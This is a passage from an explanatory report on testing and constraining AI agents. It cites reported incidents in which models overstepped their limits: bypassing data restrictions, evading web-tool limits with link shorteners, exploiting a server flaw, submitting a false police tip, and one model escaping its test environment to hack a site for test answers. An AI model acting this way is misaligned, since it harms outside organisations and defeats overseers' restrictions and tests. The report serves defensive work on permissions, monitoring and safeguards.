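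Nanda would still use internal methods alongside others, because internal methods may catch what behavioural tests miss. How much they add depends on whether the two kinds of test fail on the same models. If behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models, internal tests miss 30%, and the misses are independent, only 6% get past both. If the internal tests miss every bad model that the behavioural tests miss, 20% still get past both.

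Both laboratories whose work appears here have adopted more modest goals for interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months. The Anthropic team now concentrates on detecting misconduct that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and finding the causes of bad behaviour after it happens.

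A supplier can therefore offer internal evidence about a particular incident, or a monitor for a particular problem, but not yet good evidence that a model contains nothing dangerous. A buyer who receives such a claim should ask how many deliberately planted faults the method found and missed.

### Failures that tests miss

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

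In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form with a false statement that it might have information about a killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, says the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.

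According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on 18 July, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

Anthropic classes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Ordinary tests could easily reward this. If an agent answers correctly using data it should have paid for but didn't, a test that checks only the answer will count a success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the whole course of an agent's actions for a similar reason, since most of its failures may be harmless and a few catastrophic.

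Other failures are too rare for a buyer's test to find. Willison (2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had affected real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a buyer who tried 1,000 runs would have roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. The week before, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a test.

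Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that even a count that large was incomplete, because the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The reliability of this result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude.

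A failure that is rare in one setting can be common in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have a 79% chance of missing the problem, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

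A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. In the four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. To check whether Claude attacked real systems only because they appeared to be fake, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

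*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like real use and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as tests. An organisation faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It is sensible to begin with copies of its systems and then move to a few live cases with someone watching.

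### What an organisation can do now

The lender can avoid much of the difficulty by giving its agent a narrower job. "Ask for missing payslips and bank statements, using one of three approved letters, and pass everything else to staff" gives the testers a list of cases, whereas "Deal with incomplete applications" has no clear boundary. The lender can widen the job later, one kind of request at a time, as it tests each.

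It should then limit what the agent is able to do:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the applicant's own file | Allowed |
| Read anyone else's file | Blocked |
| Send an approved letter | Allowed once a separate program has matched the name and address |
| Write any other email | Draft only, and a member of staff sends it |
| Change an income or debt figure | Only with a loan officer's approval |
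| Open outside websites or submit forms | Blocked |

The software around the agent has to enforce these limits. The false murder tip shows what can happen when an organisation relies on written instructions and accidentally leaves something out. Blocks can fail too, so staff should try to reach an outside website from the agent's account before launch and after every system change.

A blocked action should also end the job, since an agent that carries on may try to get the same result another way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a safeguard for Anthropic's own tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The lender's version could be much simpler, because the lender already has a list of forbidden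 actions.

Output checks should first target the errors that agents are known to make. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in the customer service tests, so an ordinary program should recalculate any figure before it reaches an applicant. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on one job in ten may be useful to someone who reads every draft, but the lender shouldn't let it send drafts that nobody has read.

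Updates to an agent need more care than updates to the credit model, which always gives the same output for the same application. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every job and the lender runs 100 jobs once before an update and once after, about nine will go from success to failure by chance alone, and about nine will go from failure to success. Staff learn much more by running each job five times before the update and five times after. If a job succeeded all five times before and only once after, chance is a poor explanation, because an agent that still had a 90% success rate would do that badly in only about one of every 2,000 sets of five runs.

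The contract should give the lender time to run these tests before the new version replaces the old one. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the agent should go back to drafting letters for staff to send until the new version passes the tests.
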